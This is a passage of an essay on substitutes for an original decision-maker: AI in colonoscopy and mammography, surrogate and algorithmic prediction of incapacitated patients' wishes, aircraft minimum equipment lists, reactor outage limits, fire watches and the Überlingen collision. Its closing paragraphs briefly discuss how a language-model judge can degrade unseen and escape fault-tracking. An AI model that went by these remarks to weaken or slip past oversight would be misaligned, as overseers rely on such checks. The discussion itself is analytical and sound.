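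The study's counts also show that the fall varied widely between centres. Detection dropped by 12.1 points at the centre that had started highest and by 0.8 points at the one that had started lowest, so part of the drop may be a return to normal after an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change. Even with AI on, the doctors found adenomas less often than before AI was introduced. This fits a general loss of attention, but it also fits a change in patients or workload unrelated to AI.

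A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but they had also gained more than a year of practice, and the change almost disappeared after adjusting for which doctors did the colonoscopies.

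"No significant difference" is again a weak claim. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate but not a fall to about 23%. The trial set no margin for an acceptable loss.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its software, but not one that keeps it and needs its doctors to work without it when it fails. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that detection without AI stayed steady after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, though doctors may have improved over the three years for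 other reasons.

Loss of skill could also distort trials that compare a substitute with the original. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors work less well without AI because they use it on other days, AI will look better than it is. In their data, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% without it to 25.3% with it, but the doctors had reached 28.4% before AI was introduced. A substitute can also pass a non-inferiority test more easily when the original gets worse.

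MASAI could have the same problem, because its radiologists alternated between the two groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives detection rates for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. By subtraction, the rates for the remaining 26,000 or so were about 7.2 and 4.5. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got better at working with the software, which would explain the rise with AI. The fall without AI is small enough to be chance, but a loss of unaided skill would also produce it. To distinguish chance from lost skill, a trial would need some radiologists who never used the software.

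## Relatives who decide in place of patients

A hospital can't test a daughter's decision for her unconscious mother the way it can test how well its radiologists read scans without software, because only the mother knows the right answer and she can't give it. Suppose the mother is on a ventilator after a stroke, her kidneys are failing, and the doctors have a day to decide whether to start dialysis. Dialysis may keep her alive with severe disabilities, and people differ widely on whether they would want that.

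*Who Decides When a Patient Can't?* (DeMartino, Dudzinski and colleagues, 2017) estimates that nearly 40% of adult medical inpatients cannot make their own decisions. In some intensive care units, the share exceeds 90%. A patient may have written an *advance directive*, a legal document that records treatment wishes or names someone to decide. But most people don't write one, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that existing directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. The decision then usually falls to a close relative, whom doctors and lawyers call a *surrogate*. This use of the word is unrelated to the surrogate endpoints of drug trials.

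Surrogates and doctors work with two standards. *Substituted judgement* means choosing what the patient would have chosen if she could decide. *Best interests* means choosing what most promotes her well-being. The two overlap, because what is good for someone depends partly on what she values, but they can conflict. A doctor might think it is in a patient's interests to be kept alive by a machine for another year with her grandchildren, although she always said she would never live that way.

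Under substituted judgement, relatives try to make the choice the patient would have made, but nobody can obtain the patient's own choice to compare with theirs. Waiting for the patient to recover doesn't solve the problem. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that patients who don't receive treatment may die, and that serious illness can change what the survivors want. Survivors' answers may therefore differ from the ones they would have given before. Researchers instead have to ask people who can still make their own decisions what they would want if they had illnesses they don't have.

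### Right two times in three

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. In each study, researchers described situations in which the patient could not decide, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or resuscitation. They separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. More than 90% of the 151 scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time.

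How good this is depends on how many patients want the treatment. Suppose 60 out of 100 do.

| | Relative predicts yes | Relative predicts no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient wants treatment | 46 | 14 | 60 |
| Patient does not | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The relatives are right about 68 patients, while a doctor who treated everyone would be right about 60. Of the 32 patients the relatives get wrong, 14 miss out on treatment they wanted and may die. The other 18 receive treatment they would have refused, but doctors can often still withdraw it.

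Surrogates chosen by patients predicted the patients' treatment preferences no more accurately than next of kin did. Surrogates who had already discussed those preferences with the patient were no more accurate either.

Later reviews found similar accuracy but mixed evidence on whether discussing the patient's wishes improves it. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%. Half of the results fell between 64% and 75%, and the full range was 33% to 100%. In one study they summarise, with 300 pairs, surrogates who had talked with the patient in detail had 1.89 times the odds of being right, which would raise a 60% chance of being right to about 74%. But in a survey of 2,750 pairs, discussion made surrogates less likely to be unsure without making them less likely to be wrong. The level of detail in the conversations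 may explain the difference, since a surrogate who has only heard "I don't want to be a burden" still doesn't know whether the patient would want to try two weeks of dialysis. Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making*, reviewed 25 studies and also found generally poor agreement, but warned that the studies' methods were inconsistent and that the results may not apply widely.

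### Whose wishes relatives report

Relatives often seem to choose what they would want for themselves. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make end-of-life choices for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants expected their partners to choose much as they themselves would. In a study of 235 pairs in the review by Clayton and colleagues, surrogates were more often wrong when they and the patient rated quality of life differently, which fits this pattern.

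Projection has some basis, since people who share a life often share values. But it can be less accurate than predicting the majority preference for every patient. In the example where 60% of patients want treatment, suppose relatives report only their own wishes, which match the patients' no more often than strangers' wishes would. The relatives would be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while predicting "yes" for everyone would be right 60% of the time.

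Relatives also match patients' choices less well when the decision depends most on the patient's values. In a small study, *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates' choices differed more from the patients' when the possible outcome was physical or mental impairment than when it was death.

Some relatives may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares accuracy studies to the *Newlywed Game*, a television show in which couples guess each other's answers, and argues that they overlook how surrogates actually decide. A daughter at the bedside can question the doctors and change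 her mind as the prognosis changes, which a questionnaire leaves out. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who defends relatives on the grounds that they know what the patient would choose.

People's own answers also vary. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model predicted a wide range of people's attitudes and preferences from interviews with them. Its accuracy of about 85% was close to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Such inconsistency limits how accurate any stand-in can look. If patients stated their settled view 90% of the time and the opposite 10% of the time, a relative who knew every settled view would score only 90%. Patients who answered twice would agree with themselves 82% of the time.

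### Predicting from surveys and personal records

If relatives are only slightly better than a guess based on what most people want, a better statistical method might predict patients' choices more accurately than relatives do. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reported that a simple indicator based on the wishes of the general population predicted about as well as surrogates did.

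Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal for a *patient preference predictor* (PPP) in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use a patient's characteristics to estimate how likely she would be to want a particular treatment.

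Suppose the model gives the mother with failing kidneys a 70% chance of refusing dialysis. If its probabilities are accurate, 70 of every 100 patients with her characteristics would refuse and 30 would accept, but its prediction doesn't show which group she belongs to. Critics objected that decisions based on such correlations don't respect patients as individuals with their own reasons.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed the P4, a language model trained further on data about one patient to predict what that patient would choose. Surrogates and doctors could take its prediction into account. Stacey Kusterbeck, writing for the medical publisher Relias Media, says the data could include health records, transcripts of conversations with clinicians and possibly social media posts, if the patient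 or surrogate has authorised their use.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if the patient left clear evidence about the treatment in question, relatives can read it themselves, and if she didn't, the model has little to work with. This seems to overlook that a model might combine hundreds of weak clues from years of messages that no relative has time to read. But only a test can show whether those clues reveal much about her wishes on dialysis.

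By April 2026, Earp's group had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest test is in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, another on information that health records are likely to contain, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. They tested the models on people outside the training data. All three were more accurate than a person's partner at predicting whether that person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best model had an average accuracy of 70.6%.

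The comparison with partners is the strongest evidence for predictors so far, because the models and the partners made predictions about the same people. But it covers only one treatment, and the answers came from a survey, not from patients facing the decision. Comparing 70.6% with the 68% in the 2006 review is less informative, because the studies in that review covered other treatments and other patients.

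Tests of language models are further from real patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of treatment choices after reading a sample of the same patient's other choices. In another experiment in that paper, accuracy rose from 53% with 5 sample questions to 64% with 10, then levelled off. An earlier version of this research, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, used 50 synthetic patients based on real answers to a survey about cancer care. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say it remains unclear whether language models can predict choices when preferences differ between patients.

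*Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) compared people's answers about their distrust of the health care system with answers from language models simulating those people. The models' answers varied too little and avoided the extremes. A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) with this fault could be accurate on average and still be wrong about patients with unusual wishes, for whom a personal prediction is most valuable.

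*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) reports that no clinic had adopted such a predictor in the 18 years since the idea first appeared. It attributes this to designs that don't account for the setting, timing and relationships of real decisions.

### Accuracy and the right to decide

In *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, Hubbard and Greenblum (2020) argue that an algorithm should take precedence over relatives if the patient has not given anyone a medical power of attorney, the legal authority to make treatment decisions. Under substituted judgement, relatives have a role because they are supposed to know what the patient would want. If an algorithm predicts this more accurately, the same reasoning favours the algorithm. A son who overrules it may be imposing his own wishes on his mother, even if he believes he is defending hers.

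Others reply that many patients want their family to decide, even if the family sometimes gets it wrong. In *Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning*, 48% of the 44 care-home residents surveyed wanted family and friends to follow their instructions exactly. Another 23% were comfortable with deviations, especially to spare their family undue burden or suffering, and 20% were unsure. In a larger survey of patients, *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014), no single goal had clear majority support.

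When a patient says "let my daughter decide", the daughter's claim to decide doesn't depend on how accurately she predicts her mother's wishes. Her mother has delegated the decision to her, which satisfies what Canale calls authority. Replacing the daughter with a program that predicts the mother's views on dialysis more accurately would still disregard the mother's view on who should decide.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should act on that decision. Even a perfect prediction would settle only the factual question. If there is a 70% chance that a patient would have refused dialysis, someone must still decide whether a 30% chance of letting her die against her wishes is acceptable, or whether to try dialysis for a week first, and take responsibility for the result.

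Supporters of predictors can reply that a preference for family may rest on a mistake. If the mother wants her daughter to decide because she thinks her daughter knows her wishes, she might change her mind on learning that relatives get patients' wishes wrong a third of the time. Many surveys that found a preference for family didn't ask for the reasons. Some evidence also suggests that most patients care more about a method's accuracy than about sparing their family stress. And if the mother named nobody, her daughter's authority comes from law or custom rather than from her mother's choice.

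The best defense of relatives is that a patient who appoints a surrogate has actually made a choice, whereas a predicted refusal is only a choice she might have made. Hubbard and Greenblum accommodate this by making an exception for patients with a medical power of attorney. The dispute is therefore mainly about patients who appointed nobody, and for them the current gain in accuracy is too small to justify overruling a family. If a predictor is right 70.6% of the time and a relative 68%, and their errors are independent, they would disagree on 43% of yes-or-no decisions, and the predictor would be right in only 53% of those disagreements. When they agreed, they would be right about 84% of the time.

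This makes a predictor more useful for reassuring relatives than for replacing them. Reassurance would be valuable, because the emotional burden of deciding often lasts months and sometimes years, according to HealthDay's report on a review by Wendler and Rid covering 2,854 surrogates. But advice from a program may be hard to refuse. A son who rejects a prediction and later doubts his decision may feel worse than if he had never seen it, so critics expect that the software would decide in practice.

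Patients could prevent much of this conflict by reviewing the predictions while they still can. Earp and colleagues describe a suggestion that a P4 draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a related project in Singapore, in which a language model learns a person's priorities by working through scenarios with them. Once the patient approves a draft, it records her own decision, not just a prediction. Her corrections would also show how accurately the model predicts her choices, which nobody can measure after she loses the ability to decide. She would need to repeat the review occasionally, since her preferences may change.

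## Aircraft and reactors operating with a safety function out of service

Airlines and nuclear plants agree with their regulators in advance which safety functions may be out of service, for how long, and what must make up for each one. A patient who approves a draft directive similarly settles in advance what should happen when she can no longer answer. Here the original is an instrument or safety system that the operator expects to repair, and the stand-in is a person, another instrument, or a restriction on what the crew may do.

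### Taking off with something broken

An aircraft's certification assumes that everything installed in it works. Taken literally, this would ground an airliner with a broken landing light even for daylight flights. A *minimum equipment list* (MEL) makes exceptions by listing the items that may be inoperative during a particular airline's flights (US Federal Aviation Administration, *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL*, 2023).

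Any equipment that affects airworthiness and is not on the aircraft's minimum equipment list must work. Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded* reproduces a US rule that bars some equipment from the list, including equipment that the certification rules require and that is essential for safe operation under all conditions. The US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, also require written authorisation to use a list.

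The manufacturer proposes a master list for the aircraft type, and a board of specialists turns it into the official version. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser. An FAA inspector has to approve the airline's list.

For each item, the list gives the number installed, the number that must work at departure, and the conditions for flying without the rest. The letter M marks a maintenance procedure that somebody must complete before the flight, such as locking a valve shut, and O marks an operating procedure for planning or conducting the flight. Other conditions limit where or when the aircraft may fly.

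The FAA rejects vague conditions in an airline's own list, such as "May be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use", which would leave a tired crew to work out which procedures require the equipment. An acceptable condition for a broken distance-measuring instrument is that the flight stays below about 24,000 feet.

Each item also has a repair deadline. The day on which somebody records the fault doesn't count.

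| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | Set individually for the item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

### A collision warning system from defect to repair

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, which reply to its radio signals. If there is a risk of collision, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), explains that an airliner carries only one TCAS and that an airline may keep flying the aircraft for up to 10 days after the system fails.

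Suppose TCAS fails on a flight that lands on the morning of 26 January. The pilot records the fault in the aircraft's logbook. A mechanic checks the airline's list, which shows one system as installed and none as required for departure, and follows the M procedure to switch the unit off and secure it. A label in the cockpit warns pilots not to rely on it, and the paperwork for each later flight mentions the fault. If the unit seems to recover, the crew still isn't allowed to use it, because the FAA counts equipment that works only some of the time as inoperative.

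The ten days begin on 27 January and end at midnight on 5 February. If the airline has not repaired the system by then, the aircraft stays on the ground, unless the airline qualifies for an extension under its authorisation.

No device replaces TCAS during those ten days. Air traffic controllers still keep aircraft apart, and pilots still watch for other aircraft through the windows. Other aircraft with TCAS can detect this one if its transponder works. Permission to fly therefore depends heavily on air traffic control working normally, which the airline can't check before each flight.

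### How long a reactor can run without a backup

In the United States, a nuclear plant's licence contains *limiting conditions for operation*, which set the minimum equipment and performance the plant needs to run safely. If the plant stops meeting one, its operators must take specified actions, each within a *completion time*, or shut the reactor down.

Emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling pumps if the electricity grid fails, are a typical example. If one of two generators breaks down, the operators commonly have an hour to check the connections to the grid, 24 hours to establish that the other generator doesn't have the same fault, and 72 hours to finish the repair. The second check guards against shared errors, because the same fault could also disable the remaining generator. If both generators are out, the operators may have only two hours to restore one.

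A completion time can come from engineering judgement or from a calculation of the added risk:

added risk = extra accident frequency × time out of service

Suppose a plant's risk of serious reactor damage is 1 in 100,000 per year with everything working and 6 in 100,000 per year with one generator out. The outage raises the risk by 5 in 100,000 per year, so three days without the generator add a risk of 0.00005 × 3/365, or about 4 in 10 million. If the regulator accepts an added risk of one in a million per outage, the generator can be out for 0.000001 / 0.00005 = 0.02 years, or about a week.

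The table extends this invented example to a backup cooling pump that doesn't need the generator's power.

| Out of service | Extra accident frequency per year | Time until the added risk reaches one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 5 in 100,000 | 7.3 days |
| Pump | 2 in 100,000 | 18 days |
| Both | 100 in 100,000 | 9 hours |

The risk with both items out of service is far higher than the sum of their separate risks, because each item backs up the other. That sum would be 7 in 100,000, which would give a limit of about five days. Rules for single outages are not enough, so operators also need to know which outages they must never allow together and which they can allow together for only a few hours.

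A limit on each outage doesn't limit the total risk either. Ten week-long outages in a year, each within its limit, would together add a risk of 1 in 100,000, doubling the plant's normal annual risk.

Shutting down also carries risk, because a reactor still produces heat afterward and needs cooling. A very short completion time can therefore make a plant less safe by forcing a shutdown. If shutting down in this example carried a risk of 5 in 10 million, it would be safer to keep running during any repair that took less than about three and a half days.

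The calculation can also account for a *compensatory measure*, an action that makes up for part of the missing protection. If extra checks halved the generator's added risk, the limit would double to about two weeks. But if nobody did the checks, the plant would run at the full added risk for twice as long as it should, and its records would show no violation.

### Patrols in place of fire detectors

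When fire detection is out of service in part of a nuclear plant, a person may have to patrol the area at set intervals, often hourly. This patrol is called a *fire watch*. The patroller may notice things that a detector can't, such as oily rags left near a hot pipe, but is in the room for only a few minutes each hour. With hourly rounds, a fire that starts at a random moment will burn for an average of half an hour, and at most an hour, before the next round.

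If the patroller misses a quarter of the rounds at random, the average time a fire burns before the patroller finds it rises from 30 minutes to 50. If nobody patrols for an eight-hour shift, a fire that starts during the shift will burn for about four hours on average before the next patrol.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, proposed a $140,000 penalty against the Tennessee Valley Authority for failing to conduct compensatory fire watches at its Browns Ferry plant, according to the NRC's enforcement report for 2016. It classed the violation as Severity Level III, on a scale where Level I is the most serious.

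This one case shows that an approved substitute can be recorded as in place when nobody is carrying it out, but not how often plants miss their patrols. A broken detector may set off a fault signal, but a person who skips a fire patrol can still sign the log, and the signature looks the same as an honest one. On most nights there is no fire to expose the false entry. Supervisors need evidence that the patroller doesn't write, such as electronic records of which doors that person opened.

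### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The BFU's 2004 report covers a mid-air collision that happened while technicians were working on the ground equipment that helps controllers keep aircraft apart. A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. The collision happened near the German town of Überlingen, in airspace that Germany had delegated to controllers in Zurich, and killed all 71 people.

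The technicians were changing how the computers at Zurich divided up the upper airspace, a job planned to take about six hours. They switched the controllers' screens to a fallback mode, which removed three aids:

- the visual conflict alert, which marks aircraft on the radar screen when they are likely to come too close;
- the automatic matching of radar targets with flight plans;
- a scale bar for judging distances.

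The technicians also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. A separate backup telephone system turned out to be faulty.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:13–21:18 | Technicians switch the radar to fallback mode |
| About 21:15 | The second controller leaves to rest |
| After 21:23 | Direct telephone lines are off |
| 21:33:24 | An alert at Karlsruhe, a neighbouring centre, warns of the conflict |
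| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:00 | An audible alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The second controller's break was an unofficial custom that managers had tolerated for years. It left one controller to do the work of two, plus parts of the supervisor's and system manager's jobs. The assistant with him was not qualified to control traffic. A delayed Airbus then needed guidance into Friedrichshafen airport, and the controller had to handle it on another radio frequency at a second workstation, where the radar screen had a different scale. He spent time trying to telephone the airport on the faulty backup system.

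He knew that in fallback mode he had to keep aircraft at least 7 nautical miles apart instead of 5, but he didn't know that the visual alert was off. Neither controller had read the written instructions about the work. The BFU considers this fairly unimportant because the instructions did not explain how the work would affect their equipment. A memorandum said that controllers would be in fallback mode but didn't mention that they would lose the alert. The departing supervisor mentioned the work only in general terms and left the technical details to the system manager, who didn't explain them either.

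The controller also didn't know he had help nearby. A second system manager had stayed on, and management had sent an expert to coordinate between controllers and technicians. The controller thought the system manager had gone home and mistook the expert for another technician.

Karlsruhe could have made up for some of this. Its controllers, who hadn't been told that the telephone lines would be off, tried eleven times to call Zurich but couldn't get through. The lines came back about a minute before the collision, and the last calls rang in Zurich. The BFU thinks the Zurich controller probably ignored them because nobody had told him that the telephones were working again.

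According to the BFU, the visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller had to instruct the Tupolev to descend by 21:33:49 for a normal descent to keep the aircraft properly separated, but he did so a minute too late. The alert would have given him roughly 50 seconds to react before that deadline.

The controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if both crews had ignored TCAS. Simulations showed that the aircraft would also have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. Instead, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. When the Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

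Air traffic control and TCAS could each have prevented the accident, but together they helped to cause it because the crews had no common rule about which to obey. The Tupolev's flight manual gave priority to air traffic control, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The BFU argues that pilots must always follow a TCAS instruction, because the system activates only when other protection has failed. In Canale's terms, a stand-in needs clear authority as well as good information, especially if the original overseer is still giving orders.

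The maintenance work only partly explains the collision. The BFU lists the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against TCAS advice as immediate causes, and the unclear TCAS rules and the night staffing as underlying causes. It says the loss of the controller's aids need not have reduced safety if Zurich had compensated for it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

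One controller with a working alert had usually been enough at night, and two controllers might have managed without the alert. The same controller had also been working alone in May 2001, when two aircraft came too close. Zurich's remedy was the scale bar, which was later missing in fallback mode.

### Five requirements and their limits

The rules for aircraft and reactors have five features that were weak or missing in Zurich.

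| Requirement | Aircraft and reactors | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Permission in advance | The approved list or licence covers the outage | Managers approved the work without dealing with its effect on controllers |
| A named compensating action | A specific procedure or patrol | Wider separation, but nothing in place of the alert |
| A deadline | Hours or days, depending on the item | A planned finishing time, but no limit on working alone |
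| Limits on combinations | Stricter rules when several items are out | One controller, no visual alert and no direct lines |
| A stop | The aircraft stays on the ground or the reactor shuts down | No clear guidance on when to call for help or halt the work |

Written rules on combinations of outages usually cover only one organisation's equipment. *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, requires the master list for each aircraft type to address multiple inoperative items. But an airline could lawfully send an aircraft without TCAS through airspace where a control centre had lost its conflict alert. Each organisation would be relying on the other's safeguard. To prevent this, they would have to share information about outages, which Zurich did not do with its neighbours.

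The rules also assume that people know how equipment fails. Engineers can say what happens when a generator won't start, and can usually tell that it hasn't. If a failure is not on an aircraft's list, the safe default is not to fly. That default is much less useful for a judge that can get worse without visibly breaking. A language model that misses more harmful cases after an update still returns every verdict, so nobody records a fault and no deadline begins.

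A repair deadline also makes sense only if a repair is possible. A mechanic can replace a TCAS unit within ten days, but nobody can restore an unconscious patient's judgement by a set date, or supply a human expert on work that no human understands. Although people would have no original judge to return to in these cases, a deadline could still force them to review the substitute or stop using it.

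Stopping is useful only when it is safe. An aircraft that has not taken off can wait for its spare part. A coding agent can often wait too, so handing control back to the user after repeated refusals is a reasonable way to stop if the user is there. The Zurich control centre could have postponed the technical work, but its controller could not tell the aircraft already in his airspace to wait until his colleague came back.
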